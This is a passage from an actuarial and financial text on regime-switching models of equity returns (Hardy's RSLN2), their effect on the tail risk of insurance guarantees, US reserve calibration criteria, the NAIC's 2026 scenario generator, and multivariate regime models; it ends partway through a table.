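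The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Over a long period each month has neighbours on both sides, so the covariances multiply the term for the difference in means by 1 + 2(λ + λ² + …), which equals (1 + λ) / (1 − λ). The long-run variance per month is

π₁σ₁² + π₂σ₂² + π₁π₂ (μ₁ − μ₂)² (1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

The first two terms are the average variance within the regimes. They do not involve λ because the surprises within a regime are independent from month to month. The product π₁π₂(μ₁ − μ₂)² is the variance that comes from not knowing which mean will apply in a given month, and the last factor accounts for the clustering of turbulent months.

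With Hardy's figures, in squared percentage points, the average variance within regimes is 16.4 and the variance between the means is 0.8. A single month therefore has a variance of 17.2 and a volatility of 4.15%, which would be 14.4% a year if the months were independent. The last factor is 1.58 / 0.42, or 3.76, which raises the variance between the means to 3.1 and the total to 19.5. The long-run volatility is then equivalent to 4.42% a month, or 15.3% a year. Differences between the means account for 5% of a single month's variance but 16% of the long-run variance.

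Annualized volatility approaches its limit quickly and is already 15.1% for a one-year return. Chan and colleagues also point out that returns over successive periods become uncorrelated as the periods lengthen. In Hardy's model, the correlation between one ten-year return and the next is about 0.001.

The increase from 14.4% to 15.3% depends on the mean return in the turbulent state, which is one of the least certain estimates. Timmermann fitted a two-state model to monthly excess returns in four countries and found a rare, volatile state with a large negative mean in three of them, but the estimates of the volatile state's mean were imprecise. Raising Hardy's turbulent mean by 1.1 points, which is at most one standard error, gives a long-run volatility of 14.6%, and lowering it by the same amount gives 16.3%.

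There is little direct evidence for the extra variance in the data either. The model implies a correlation of only 0.028 between one month's return and the next, while the standard error of such a correlation over 528 months is about 0.044. The correlation between successive squared returns, which measures volatility clustering, is larger at 0.09, so the estimate of λ probably depends more on volatility than on average returns. RSLN2 applies the same λ to both because the mean and volatility switch together. If low average returns were less persistent than high volatility, the long-run variance would be smaller. In the drawdown model, it can even be lower than it would be if monthly returns were independent.

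### Persistence and the risk of a loss

Persistence can change long-term risk without changing the distribution of a single month's return. That distribution depends on the transition probabilities only through π₁ and π₂, which stay the same if both switching probabilities are multiplied by the same number. The table compares Hardy's chain with one with independent months and one that switches half as often as Hardy's. In every row, the market is turbulent 9.5% of the time, and monthly returns have the same mean, volatility, skew and kurtosis.

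| | λ | Standard deviation of turbulent months in ten years | Long-run volatility per year | Chance of a loss over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent months | 0 | 3.2 | 14.4% | 0.6% |
| Hardy's estimates | 0.58 | 6.2 | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Half the switching rates | 0.79 | 9.2 | 16.8% | 2.4% |

Hardy's chain doubles the chance of a loss compared with independent months, though it raises long-run volatility by only about 6%. Halving the switching rates doubles the chance again. A histogram of monthly returns would look the same in all three cases, so an actuary who checks only that histogram could misjudge the risk of a guarantee by a factor of four.

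Only part of this comes from the higher variance. A normal distribution with the same ten-year mean and variance as Hardy's model gives a 0.8% chance of a loss. The rest of the 1.2% comes from the shape of the mixture, because decades with many turbulent months have both a lower mean and a higher variance. If the two regimes had equal means, persistence would leave the long-run variance unchanged and the distribution symmetric, but it would still thicken the tails because some decades would be much more volatile than others.

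RSLN2's regimes follow a Markov chain, so the chance of leaving turbulence is 38% a month whether the spell began last month or a year ago. Hidden semi-Markov models let that chance depend on how long the spell has lasted. If real spells have the same average lengths as Hardy's but vary more around them, the number of turbulent months in a decade also varies more, and very bad decades are more common than RSLN2 implies.

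### How the shape changes with the horizon

Over longer horizons, the distribution of log returns gets closer to a normal one.

| Horizon | Mean log return | Standard deviation | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0% | 4.1% | −0.52 | 5.3 |
| 1 year | 11.6% | 15.1% | −0.50 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 116% | 48% | −0.18 | 3.1 |
| 30 years | 347% | 84% | −0.11 | 3.05 |

This follows from the central limit theorem, which also holds when months are weakly dependent. If months were independent, skew would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the horizon, and excess kurtosis in inverse proportion to the horizon itself. Persistent regimes delay this shrinkage. The skew of a two-month return is −0.58, stronger than that of a one-month return, because one turbulent month is often followed by another. Even over a full year the skew has hardly weakened, whereas with independent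 months it would have fallen to −0.15. Between ten and thirty years, both measures shrink at almost exactly the rates for independent months.

Appleby, Lynch and colleagues proved that, in continuous time, a share price with Markov switching has the same long-run growth, and the same deviations from its trend, as geometric Brownian motion, the process behind the lognormal model. Over a long enough period, the two-regime model therefore behaves like a lognormal model with a somewhat higher volatility. Ten years is not quite long enough for someone who has sold a guarantee, because the centre of the distribution becomes normal before the tails do, and the normal approximation still understates the chance of a loss by about a third.

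The tails thin out more slowly the longer volatility persists. Chan and colleagues fitted a GARCH model to monthly S&P 500 returns from 1945 to 2002 and calculated the kurtosis it implies over longer periods. The kurtosis fell from 4.92 for a month to 4.18 for a year, 3.52 for five years and 3.29 for ten. The monthly figure is lower than in Hardy's RSLN2 model, but the ten-year figure is higher. In the GARCH model, the effect of a shock on volatility has a half-life of almost nine months, compared with 1.3 months for a regime in RSLN2.

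Some financial data show even longer memory. The economist Thomas Lux applied a switching model with several volatility components to daily share indices, exchange rates and bonds. With enough components, the model reproduced the apparent long memory. A single two-state chain cannot do this, because all its correlations fade at the rate λ.

Chan and colleagues also tried independent draws from a stable distribution, which has infinite variance and keeps the same shape however many months are added together, so its tails never thin out. It described ordinary bad years less well than the GARCH model did. The worst 2.5% of years had losses of at least 16% in the stable model and at least 23% in the GARCH model, compared with 22% at the middle of the range of historical estimates.

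### Why the mean dominates

The estimated mean becomes more important at longer horizons, while the shape of the distribution matters less. An error in the monthly mean is repeated every month, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. The random variation of returns grows only with the square root of the horizon, because good and bad months partly cancel.

The long-run variance implies a standard error of 4.42% / √528, or 0.19 percentage points, for the average monthly log return over 528 months of data. That amounts to 2.3 points a year, 23 over ten years and 69 over thirty. The thirty-year error is not far below the 84-point standard deviation of the return itself. The two would be equal for a 44-year forecast, which is as long as the data.

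In Hardy's model, the median value of one unit after thirty years is about 32. The median would be 16 if the true mean were one standard error lower, and 64 if it were one standard error higher. By comparison, the remaining skew and kurtosis lower the fifth percentile of the thirty-year accumulation factor only from about 8.1 to 7.9. Choosing between two models of the monthly tails may therefore settle only a minor part of a thirty-year forecast. A lasting change in the mean after the end of the data would accumulate in the same way as an error in the estimated mean.

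The overall mean is no easier to estimate with a regime-switching model, which builds it from a calm mean, a turbulent mean and the share of time spent in each regime. The errors in these three estimates are related. If the search classifies a few more poor months as turbulent, the calm mean and the turbulent share both rise, while the overall mean changes little. Sampling from the posterior distribution preserves these links, which the examples above ignore by changing one estimate at a time.

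### Simulating contracts that depend on the path

The exact distribution is enough for a guarantee that depends only on the final value of the index. A fixed percentage charge is easy to include, because it lowers every month's log return by the same amount. But many contracts also depend on the path the index takes. A death benefit is paid at an unknown date, and the insurer's income from charges rises and falls with the fund. Some contracts let the policyholder raise the guarantee after the fund has grown. For these contracts, two paths with the same number of turbulent months can lead to very different costs, so counting those months is not enough. Hardy calls simulation the fundamental tool for analysing these liabilities.

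RSLN2 is easy to simulate. The program draws a starting regime from either the filtered or the long-run probabilities. For each month, it draws the next regime from the transition probabilities, then draws a normal log return with that regime's mean and volatility. It applies the contract's terms as it goes and repeats this for thousands of paths.

In *Modeling Aggregated Returns with Application to Segregated Fund Guarantees*, Singh (2006) tested whether longer time steps could replace monthly ones. Segregated funds are Canadian insurance contracts that combine an investment fund with guarantees. The contract Singh modeled guaranteed an initial $100 at death or after ten years. During the first twenty years, the policyholder could reset the guarantee to the fund's current value. Each reset started a new ten-year term, so the contract could last thirty years. Every simulated month, the program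 checked whether the policyholder had died, deducted charges and determined whether to reset the guarantee.

Singh first used the plain lognormal model, for which the yearly distribution follows exactly from the monthly one. Simulating in yearly steps was about ten times faster than in monthly steps and, without resets, gave nearly the same losses. The results differed more with resets. For a new contract on a fund modelled on the S&P 500, with a reset whenever the fund was above the guarantee, the average loss in the worst 5% of 50,000 paths was $46.78 with monthly steps and $38.76 with yearly ones. Both simulations had the correct distribution for the fund at the end of each year, but the yearly one left out the highs during the year at which policyholders would have reset.

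Simulation also allows policyholders' behaviour to depend on the regime. For the regime-switching model, Singh assumed that they would reset after any gain in the volatile regime but wait for a 20% gain in the calm one, reasoning that people watch their money more closely in uncertain times. This is plausible, but policyholders, like actuaries, cannot observe the regime. A more realistic rule would use the filtered probability or recent returns.

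Simulation is flexible but adds random error, which is proportionally largest for the rare outcomes that matter most. With 10,000 paths and a true chance of a ten-year loss of 1.2%, about 120 paths end in a loss, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points. Before adding deaths and resets, an actuary can check the program by running it for a simple maturity guarantee and comparing the result with the exact distribution from the recursion. Hardy's Excel workbook does both calculations.

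## Insurance guarantees: from the model to reserves and capital rules

Once an insurer has simulated thousands of paths for a share index, it has to convert them into an amount of money to hold. It does this mainly for variable annuities in the United States and segregated funds in Canada. Under both, the policyholder pays a premium into investment funds and receives whatever they earn, less a yearly charge. The insurer adds a guarantee, in the simplest case to return the premium at death or maturity. A roll-up raises the guaranteed amount by a fixed percentage each year, and a ratchet raises it to the fund's value on set dates if that is higher.

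In effect, the insurer has sold a put option on the fund. If the fund is below the guaranteed amount when a claim falls due, the insurer pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing. Policyholders pay for the guarantee through part of the yearly charge, which is a percentage of the fund, so the insurer's income falls when it is most likely to have to pay out on the guarantee.

### From simulated paths to a reserve

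On each path, the insurer calculates the fund's value month by month, after charges, and adds up the net cost of the guarantee:

cost = Σₜ dₜ [qₜ max(0, Gₜ − Fₜ) − c lₜ Fₜ]

Here Fₜ is the value of the fund in month t and Gₜ is the guaranteed amount. qₜ is the share of policyholders who die or reach maturity that month, lₜ is the share who still hold the contract, c is the monthly charge for the guarantee, and dₜ discounts the result to today. Insurers can use expected death rates because deaths, unlike shortfalls in the fund, average out over many policyholders.

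The example is a $100 premium with a money-back guarantee after ten years and charges of 3% a year. For simplicity, nobody dies or leaves early, and the costs are neither discounted nor reduced by the insurer's charge income. The middle column of the table uses Hardy's two-regime estimates for the S&P 500. The column before it uses a single lognormal distribution with the same mean and monthly volatility, and the last column lowers the two-regime mean by two percentage points a year.

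| | One regime | Two regimes | Two regimes, lower mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a claim | 3.0% | 4.3% | 8.9% |
| Average cost over all paths | $0.45 | $0.81 | $1.83 |
| CTE 70 | $1.50 | $2.70 | $6.10 |
| CTE 98 | $21 | $32 | $44 |

The conditional tail expectation, or CTE, is the average cost over the most expensive paths. With 10,000 paths, CTE 70 averages the worst 3,000 and CTE 98 averages the worst 200. In the two-regime column, about 430 paths lead to a claim, and the average claim is $19. Averaged over the worst 3,000 paths, those claims give a CTE 70 of $2.70. A percentile would be a poor basis for a reserve here. Fewer than 5% of paths lead to a claim, so the 95th percentile of the cost is zero, and it would still be zero if every claim were twice as large.

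The second regime raises CTE 70 by 80% and CTE 98 by about 50%. Lowering the mean has a larger effect on the first three rows and about the same effect on CTE 98. Both changes are within the uncertainty of the data, since the standard error of the mean is about 2.3 points a year.

The rules for variable annuities that US state regulators set through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) distinguish the reserve, which the insurer records as its liability, from capital, a further buffer against worse outcomes. In NAIC's *Amendment Proposal Form*, a draft from April 2025, the reserve depends on CTE 70, the average of the worst 30% of outcomes, while capital had depended on CTE 98. An insurer that runs only 1,000 paths bases CTE 98 on the worst 20. The draft therefore asks companies that use fewer than 10,000 paths to estimate the sampling error and show that they have not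 materially understated the result.

### The cost of a second regime

Soon afterwards, Robert Stone used Hardy's parameters in *Risks and Rewards* to price four death benefits on a 65-year-old man's variable annuity, invested entirely in shares. He projected the account under Hardy's single lognormal model and under the two-regime model, both fitted to the same data, and kept all other assumptions the same. The results are in basis points (hundredths of a percent) of the fund per year.

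| Death benefit | Mean, one regime | Mean, two regimes | 90th percentile, one regime | 90th percentile, two regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of premium | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 3% roll-up | 2.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Two-year ratchet | 5.5 | 7.0 | 10.9 | 14.5 |
| Higher of roll-up and ratchet | 6.2 | 7.9 | 12.5 | 16.7 |

The 90th percentile, which Stone says companies often used to set these charges, is 33% to 50% higher with two regimes. On a fund of $100,000, the return-of-premium guarantee costs $48 a year instead of $32. The amounts are small because a death benefit costs money only if the policyholder dies while the fund is worth less than the guarantee.

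The simplest guarantee has the largest proportional increase because it pays only if the fund is below its starting value. After several years, that requires a very bad run of returns, and the two models differ most on such runs. A ratchet pays after a fall from a recent high, which happens often enough under either model that the tail matters less.

Stone also repeated the lognormal calculation with higher volatilities, which helps explain the difference. The 90th-percentile cost of the return-of-premium benefit rose from 3.2 basis points at 14.4% volatility to 3.8 at 15% and 6.0 at 17%. By interpolation, a lognormal model would need a volatility of about 16% to match the two-regime cost of 4.8. Hardy's model has a long-run volatility of 15.3%, at which the lognormal cost would be about 4.1. Clustering of turbulent months, which raises the long-run variance, therefore seems to explain a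 little over half of the increase from 3.2 to 4.8, and the shape of the tail seems to explain most of the rest. The comparison probably understates the effect of regimes slightly, because the two-regime model also has a somewhat higher mean log return than the 0.9% a month Stone used for the lognormal.

### Similar fits, different capital

Choosing between one regime and two is fairly easy, because the one-regime lognormal model fits monthly returns badly, but choosing among models that all fit well is harder. Hardy and colleagues found the gap in capital requirements between two such models under what they call the static, or actuarial, approach, in which an insurer sets aside money based on simulated losses and holds it instead of trading to hedge the guarantee as the market moves. Any error in the tail of the model therefore directly affects the amount the insurer holds.

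They responded by extending the bootstrap, which builds artificial histories by resampling the real one. They wanted to find out whether the data better supported an optimistic or a pessimistic view of long-term losses.

Later figures show how large such a disagreement can be. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), a professional body that advises US regulators, fitted several models to S&P 500 returns from March 1957 to December 2022. One was RSLN2, and another was the drawdown model, in which expected returns rise after a fall. With both adjusted to the same mean return of 8.75% a year, the Academy's annualized returns imply these values for one unit after twenty years:

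| | RSLN2 | Drawdown model |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.15 | 1.84 |
| 1st percentile | 0.67 | 1.32 |

Under RSLN2, an insurer that guarantees the premium for twenty years has a 1% chance of having to cover a shortfall of at least a third of it, even before charges are deducted. Under the drawdown model, the fund has grown by about a third at the first percentile.

The drawdown model had the higher log likelihood, 1,421 against 1,413, with two more parameters. By the usual tests that is good evidence in its favour, but it comes from monthly returns, and the data contain only three non-overlapping twenty-year periods. The Academy accepted that the model had theoretical and empirical support but did not use it to derive its proposed standards, because the estimates were sensitive to the data period and might understate events like the Great Depression. Like Canada's regulator, which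 had refused such models, the Academy chose caution when the data were inconclusive. That is reasonable for a capital rule, though it does not make the pessimistic forecast more accurate.

### The 2005 calibration criteria

A company that can choose its own model has a reason to prefer one that makes its guarantees look cheap. This became a practical problem when the Canadian Institute of Actuaries and the American Academy of Actuaries introduced requirements for stochastic modelling. Hardy and colleagues note that these requirements led actuaries to propose competing models. As a compromise, the Academy recommended in June 2005 that US regulators let insurers use any model for share returns, as long as its accumulation factors were spread widely enough.

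The American Academy of Actuaries' *Equity Return Calibration Criteria* (2013) gives the standard in full:

| Horizon | 2.5th percentile | 5th | 10th | 90th | 95th | 97.5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| 5 years | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.72 |
| 10 years | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.16 | 3.63 | 4.36 | 5.12 |
| 20 years | – | 1.51 | 2.10 | 9.02 | 11.70 | – |

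To apply the test, a company sorts its simulated accumulation factors for each horizon. Over ten years, for example, the 5th percentile must be no higher than 0.94 and the 95th no lower than 4.36. The test sets limits on the upper percentiles because ratchets and resets cost most when the market rises and then falls, so a model with too few good outcomes would understate their cost.

The historical record is too short to estimate these numbers from it directly. Even for one-year returns, the 48 years of data to 2003 give a 5th percentile anywhere from 0.76 to 0.89, depending on the month in which each year starts. The Academy therefore fitted several models to daily S&P 500 returns, including dividends. Its main reference was a stochastic log volatility model, in which random shocks move the logarithm of volatility away from an average and it drifts back. The Academy also considered regime-switching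 models, and set the final limits loosely enough that other reasonable models could pass.

The NAIC made the most important choice itself by requiring a long-run average return of 8.75% a year, although data from 1955 to 2003 implied more than 10.5%. In these standards, the average return is the rate at which the expected accumulation factor grows. For Hardy's fitted model that rate is 13.5%, and the 5th percentile of its ten-year accumulation factor is about 1.40, so the model fails the test by a wide margin. If an actuary lowers both regimes' means until the average return is 8.75%, and changes nothing else, the 5th percentile falls to 0.91 and the model passes at this horizon.

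### What new data changed

The financial crisis tested the criteria. US shares lost 43.3% between February 2008 and February 2009, and October 2008 was the second-worst month since 1955. The Academy's 2013 review therefore added nine years of data and refitted the log volatility model. Typical volatility was slightly lower in the new fit, but volatility took longer to return to its average after a shock. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the 5th percentile of the twenty-year factor would have moved from 1.51 to 1.49, and the one-year figure would have stayed at 0.84. The Academy saw no material statistical evidence for changing the criteria.

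The original model, fitted to data ending in 2003, implied a 0.29% probability of a monthly log return of −17.3% or worse, or about one such month every 29 years. The log return in October 2008 was −18.3%. This comparison is a persuasive check on the model's volatility.

The review tested the long-run forecast much less, because it kept the mean at 8.75% throughout. Including the new years had lowered the historical average from above 10.5% to above 9.6%. If the criteria had followed that average, the drop of roughly 0.9 points would have cut the twenty-year factors by about 15%, compared with the 1% change that the review found. The Academy acknowledged that history is a far better guide to volatility than to the average return, and thought that pragmatism and prudence should count as much as the data in setting the average.

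The Academy refit the models in 2023 because it had ten more years of returns, many of them very good. This time it published results for three different means. The table shows the 5th percentile in each version of the standard.

| Horizon | 2005 standard | Data to 2012, mean 8.75% | Data to 2022, mean 8.75% | Data to 2022, mean 10% | Data to 2022, mean 11.64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
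| 5 years | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 10 years | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| 20 years | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 2.03 | 2.60 |

The mean hardly matters at one year. At twenty years, with the mean fixed, nearly two decades of new data raised the factor from 1.51 to 1.62, or 7%. Replacing the 8.75% mean with the historical 11.64% raises it from 1.62 to 2.60, or 60%. The gap keeps growing, and by fifty years the factor is 8.63 with the lower mean and 28.30 with the historical one.

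The difference comes almost entirely from compounding different means, rather than from the shape of the distribution. The 11.64% is an average over four models, and the log volatility model that sets the twenty-year figure has a fitted mean of 11.37%. Over twenty years, the gap between 11.37% and 8.75% multiplies every outcome by 1.61, and 1.62 × 1.61 is 2.61.

The data do not rule out either mean. With annual volatility of about 15.4% and almost 66 years of returns, the standard error of the average log return is 1.9 percentage points a year. The imposed mean is about 2.6 percentage points below the historical mean in log terms, or 1.4 standard errors.

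The Academy's committee did not agree on a figure for the mean. Some members felt that 8.75% was too low, while 11.64% seemed too high for a forecast. The committee did agree that the mean should be a best estimate and that prudence should come from the CTE level, because a low mean is not cautious for every company. Some products and hedging strategies do worse when returns are high. For a plain money-back guarantee, a low mean does add caution, and the CTE adds more. In the earlier $100 example, lowering the mean by two percentage points more than doubled CTE 70. A regulator who looks only at the CTE level would therefore miss much of the rule's prudence.

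Even with the mean fixed, the factors depend on the choice of model. The 2023 tables use four reference models, including RSLN2, and for the lower percentiles they take the highest factor any of them gives. The limit of 1.62 comes from the log volatility model. RSLN2 gives 1.15, with a much more persistent turbulent regime than in Hardy's estimates. Switching between these two models changes the twenty-year factor by about 40%, which is less than the effect of changing the mean but far more than the effect of the new data. A company that only just meets such a standard would hold considerably less than RSLN2 implies.

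### The 2026 generator

For most of this period, US rules supplied a set of scenarios but let companies use alternatives. In its 2013 review, the Academy still preferred company models, which it thought would encourage research and avoid relying too heavily on one model being correct. It conceded that prescribed scenarios are simpler to use and make companies easier to compare.

Regulators have since become more prescriptive. In August 2025, NAIC members adopted a new Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) for reserves and capital (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC Adopts Key Initiatives to Help Ensure Payment of Claims*, 2025). The changes to the Valuation Manual, which contains the reserve rules, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a related NAIC accounting proposal. The investment manager Conning runs the generator and publishes 10,000 scenarios a month for interest rates, shares and bond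 funds. The April 2025 draft still allowed insurers that write variable annuities to use another interest-rate generator if it met set requirements.

The share model has no regimes. It combines volatility that changes continuously with occasional sudden jumps in price. The Academy fitted a similar model in 2023, and its equations show the mechanism. The variance vₜ moves part of the way back to its long-run level τ² each month, with a random shock:

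vₜ = ζ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − ζ) τ² + shock

The monthly log return then has an ordinary part and a jump part:

yₜ = drift + √(vₜ₋₁ / 12) εₜ + Jₜ

Jₜ is zero in most months. The chance of a jump is proportional to the variance, so crashes are more likely when markets are already volatile. The ordinary shocks to returns and variance are negatively correlated, so volatility tends to rise as prices fall. In the Academy's fit, the average jump was −14.7% in log terms, and jumps occurred about once every twenty years at normal volatility. Shocks to the variance had a half-life of about eight months, compared with 1.3 months for a regime in Hardy's model.

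In Conning's *Episode 4*, a podcast from July 2025, Daniel Finn said that jumps were a main difference between the new generator and the old one, which used the log volatility model. He said the old generator could not produce monthly falls of 15% to 20% as often. The difference is probably modest, because the old model already assigned a realistic probability to a fall like October 2008's, and in the Academy's 2023 comparison its monthly returns had a kurtosis of 7.0, higher than the 5.8 of the Academy's own jump model. Finn also said that Conning had calibrated the new share model to targets similar to the old ones, so results for shares would change much less than those for interest rates.

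### Cutting the link to interest rates

Conning's standard share model adds the current short-term interest rate to the average share return. This keeps the equity risk premium (the expected return on shares minus the return on safe assets) roughly constant. Regulators had Conning remove this link between share returns and interest rates.

The problem appeared in the first industry trial, which compared different starting dates. In the standard model, interest rates return to normal fairly quickly, so starting with rates near zero changes cumulative share returns over thirty years by only 1% or 2%. The regulators also wanted scenarios in which rates stay low for a long time. Finn said that when rates recovered that slowly, cumulative share returns differed by 15% or 20% between a normal start and the conditions of 2020. Companies feared that their reserves would swing with every change in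 interest rates. The final version instead uses a correlation that lets shares and interest rates move together without changing the average share return.

The Academy had based its case for a constant average share return on evidence as well as convenience. It fitted a model with three possible relationships between share returns and interest rates, using data from 1953 to 2020. Expected share returns rose one for one with interest rates about 10% of the time, did not respond to them about 60% of the time, and fell one for one about 30% of the time. It also tested the two simple assumptions, a constant return and a constant premium over interest rates, at different levels of interest rates. The tests could not reject either assumption in the middle 80% of the data. A constant premium fitted badly when rates were in their highest tenth (p-value 1.6%) or lowest tenth (0.3%).

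This is better evidence against a constant premium than for a constant return. When rates were in their lowest tenth, the data also reject a constant return at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of 2.4%. Oddly, a constant average return of 8.75% would also mean that the expected premium of shares over cash is 7.75 points when cash yields 1%, but only 3.75 points when it yields 5%.

Because the mean is constant, neither the scenarios nor the reserves respond to signs that average share returns have changed until somebody revises the target. In practice, a committee has to decide whether a structural break in share returns has occurred. The Academy noted that major and lasting changes in monetary policy or markets might justify a review of the target.

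### Phasing in the new reserves

A new generator can change a company's reserves suddenly, so the rules let companies spread the effect over up to 36 months. The April 2025 draft also allowed up to seven years with the approval of the company's home-state regulator. Under that draft, a company had to choose its method before its year-end 2026 valuation and could not change it later.

The draft offered two methods. Under the amortization method, the company calculates its reserve at 1 January 2026 with both generators and fixes the difference C. It then deducts a shrinking part of C from the new reserve D:

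reported reserve = D − C × (B − A) / B

B is the phase-in's length in months, and A is the number of months that have passed. Suppose the old generator gives a reserve of $90 million and the new one $120 million, so C is $30 million. If the new reserve is $125 million at the end of 2026, the company reports 125 − 30 × 24/36, or $105 million.

The alternative is a weighted average of the old and new reserves, which requires calculating both at every valuation. At the end of 2026 it gives the old reserve a weight of two thirds and the new one a weight of one third. The methods differ most after a shock. If a market fall during 2026 raised the new reserve to $200 million and the old one to $140 million, the company would report $180 million under amortization but $160 million under the weighted average, because amortization spreads only the gap measured on the first day, while the weighted average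 also spreads any later widening.

Baker Tilly (2026), an accounting firm, reports that revisions to the statutory accounting rules now extend the disclosure requirements to this phase-in.

### Recalibration and governance

Because so many reserves depend on one generator, a mistake in it affects the whole industry. The 2026 draft of NAIC's *Generator of Economic Scenarios (GOES) Model Governance Framework* rates every model involved as high risk, partly for this reason. The draft requires Conning and NAIC staff to check the scenarios separately before publication on the first business day of each month. If they find an error they cannot fix in time, companies are to use the previous month's scenarios with adjustments.

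The monthly update changes only the starting conditions, such as current interest rates and share volatility. Each year Conning and NAIC staff compare the previous year's outcomes with the projections and recommend whether to adjust the parameters that determine the long-run distribution. A full recalibration takes place every five years, when regulators also consider whether the model is still fit for purpose. They can act sooner if economic conditions or Federal Reserve policy change significantly, or if the scenarios start to fail the acceptance criteria.

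The annual comparison can catch coding errors or unrealistic volatility, but it is a very weak test of average share returns. With annual volatility of 15.3%, the average annual return estimated from five years of data has a standard error of 6.8 points. A permanent drop of three points a year would lower every twenty-year accumulation factor by 45%, but would be less than half a standard error at the first recalibration. Regulators would have to act on economic judgement long before the returns gave clear evidence of the drop.

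The first months of operation seem to have gone smoothly. In a July 2026 letter, included in NAIC's *Meeting Materials Packet* (2026), the American Council of Life Insurers wrote that there had been no major incidents and that minor ones were becoming rarer. It asked for published measures of delays and errors, and for permanent access to past scenarios, which companies need for audits. According to NAIC's *Life Actuarial (A) Task Force's August 10-11, 2026, Minutes* (2026), regulators agreed that staff should revise the governance framework and reopen it for comment. They also approved a software update after tests showed that it did not change the scenarios.

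## Modelling shares, bonds, interest rates and inflation together

Few long-term investors hold only shares. A pension fund may hold shares and bonds to pay pensions that rise with inflation, and it is in most trouble if several of these move against it in the same years. A joint regime-switching model can show how likely that is, unlike separate forecasts of each series, because each regime has its own correlations as well as its own means and volatilities.

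The simplest joint model replaces the single return with a list of returns:

yₜ = μ(sₜ) + εₜ,  where εₜ is normal with covariance matrix Ω(sₜ)

One hidden chain determines the regime for every series, so they all switch in the same month. Hamilton's filter works as before but uses the joint density of all the returns. A month in which shares fall and bonds rise can therefore point to a regime that neither return would identify alone.

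This model links the series in two ways. Within a regime, their random shocks are correlated. Their means also change together when the regime changes, so the long-run covariance of shares and bonds in a single month is

Σᵢ πᵢ Covᵢ + Σᵢ πᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the mean returns on shares and bonds in regime i, and πᵢ is its long-run probability. Two assets can have a negative correlation within a regime and still do badly together, if both have low means in that regime.

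### Separate chains that are partly linked

A single Markov chain poorly describes series that switch regimes at different times. In *A Multiple Markov Switching Model for Actuarial Use in South Africa*, Maitland (2010) gave each of four South African series its own two regimes, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2006.

| | First regime | Second regime | Average spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 4% | 12% | 8 years each |
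| Short-term interest rate | 5.5% | 17.5% | 5 and 3 years |
| 20-year bond yield | 8.5% | 14.5% | 9 and 14 years |
| Share return above cash | −3%, volatility 31% | 14%, volatility 15% | 1½ and 2¼ years |

Four series with two regimes each have 16 possible combinations of regimes, and a standard joint model would need separate means, volatilities and correlations for each combination. Maitland instead fits the four models separately, then estimates a single set of correlations between their random shocks, none larger than 0.21. To link the timing of the series' switches, he multiplies their smoothed probabilities to find how likely each combination was in each pair of neighbouring quarters, then adds up the expected number of moves from one combination to another. Inflation and interest rates were often high in the same years, so these counts preserve much of the link between them.

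The regimes of the four series are strongly linked. In the fitted chain, low inflation, low short-term and long-term interest rates, and calm share markets occur together 23.5% of the time, compared with about 9% if the four series switched independently. But short-term and long-term rates are in matching regimes only 76% of the time, so a single two-state chain would put one of them in the wrong regime in about 24% of quarters.

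Sixteen combinations require a transition matrix with 240 free probabilities, but the data contain only 185 moves from one quarter to the next. Maitland's rarest combination has a long-run probability of 0.3%, or about half a quarter in the whole sample.

Even a single series may have switched only a few times. South African inflation was high almost continuously from 1973 to 1994. When Maitland fitted a version of the inflation model to data ending in 1998, the estimated probability of staying in the high regime was exactly 1, which implies that high inflation would never end once it began. The estimate was reasonable given the data, but he rejected it for forecasting, and later inflation data showed that he was right to do so.

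He also warns against projecting with the matrix fitted to the full sample, because South Africa adopted inflation targeting in 2000. He suggests keeping the more stable estimates and lowering the probability that high inflation persists. With the fitted values, inflation is high about half the time and averages roughly 8%. Lowering the quarterly probability of staying in the high regime from 0.97 to 0.90 reduces the share of time with high inflation to about 24% and average inflation to roughly 6%. This about halves the typical price level after thirty years.

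### Forty-eight parameters

For a shared chain with k regimes, n series and no dependence on past returns, the number of parameters is

k [n + n(n + 1)/2 + (k − 1)]

Three assets and four regimes need 48 parameters: 12 means, 24 variances and covariances, and 12 transition probabilities. The formula is a special case of one in *Are the Dynamic Linkages Between the Macroeconomy and Asset Prices Time-Varying?* (Guidolin and Ono, 2005), where each series also depends on the previous month's values of all the series. The paper models eight US series, including share and bond returns, inflation and industrial production, from 1926 to 2004. With one month of past values, the model has 218 parameters for two regimes and 444 for four. The best-fitting model had four regimes but kept the effects of past values the same in all of them, which reduces the count to 252, for 937 months of data.

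A long sample does not help much if one regime is rare. *Strategic Asset Allocation and Consumption Decisions under Multivariate Regime Switching* (Guidolin and Timmermann, 2005) fits the 48-parameter model to 552 months of US returns from 1954 to 1999. The crash regime has a long-run probability of 9%, or about 50 months, in roughly 25 spells of two months each. Three means, three volatilities, three correlations and three transition probabilities have to be estimated from those months. The estimated probability of moving directly from the crash regime to the bull regime is 2.4% a month, or about one such move in 46 years, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points.

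A model with fewer regimes would need fewer parameters but fit worse. Guidolin and Timmermann found two or three regimes in each of shares and bonds when modelled separately. The two sets of regimes were only weakly linked, so a shared chain needed four states to describe both. Models with fewer regimes also failed their tests of the shape of the return distribution by a wide margin.

### Crash, slow growth, bull and recovery

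The three assets are large-company shares, small-company shares and ten-year Treasury bonds. Each asset's return is its excess over the return on Treasury bills, which serve as cash.

| | Crash | Slow growth | Bull | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shares, mean per month | −5.1% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 5.2% |
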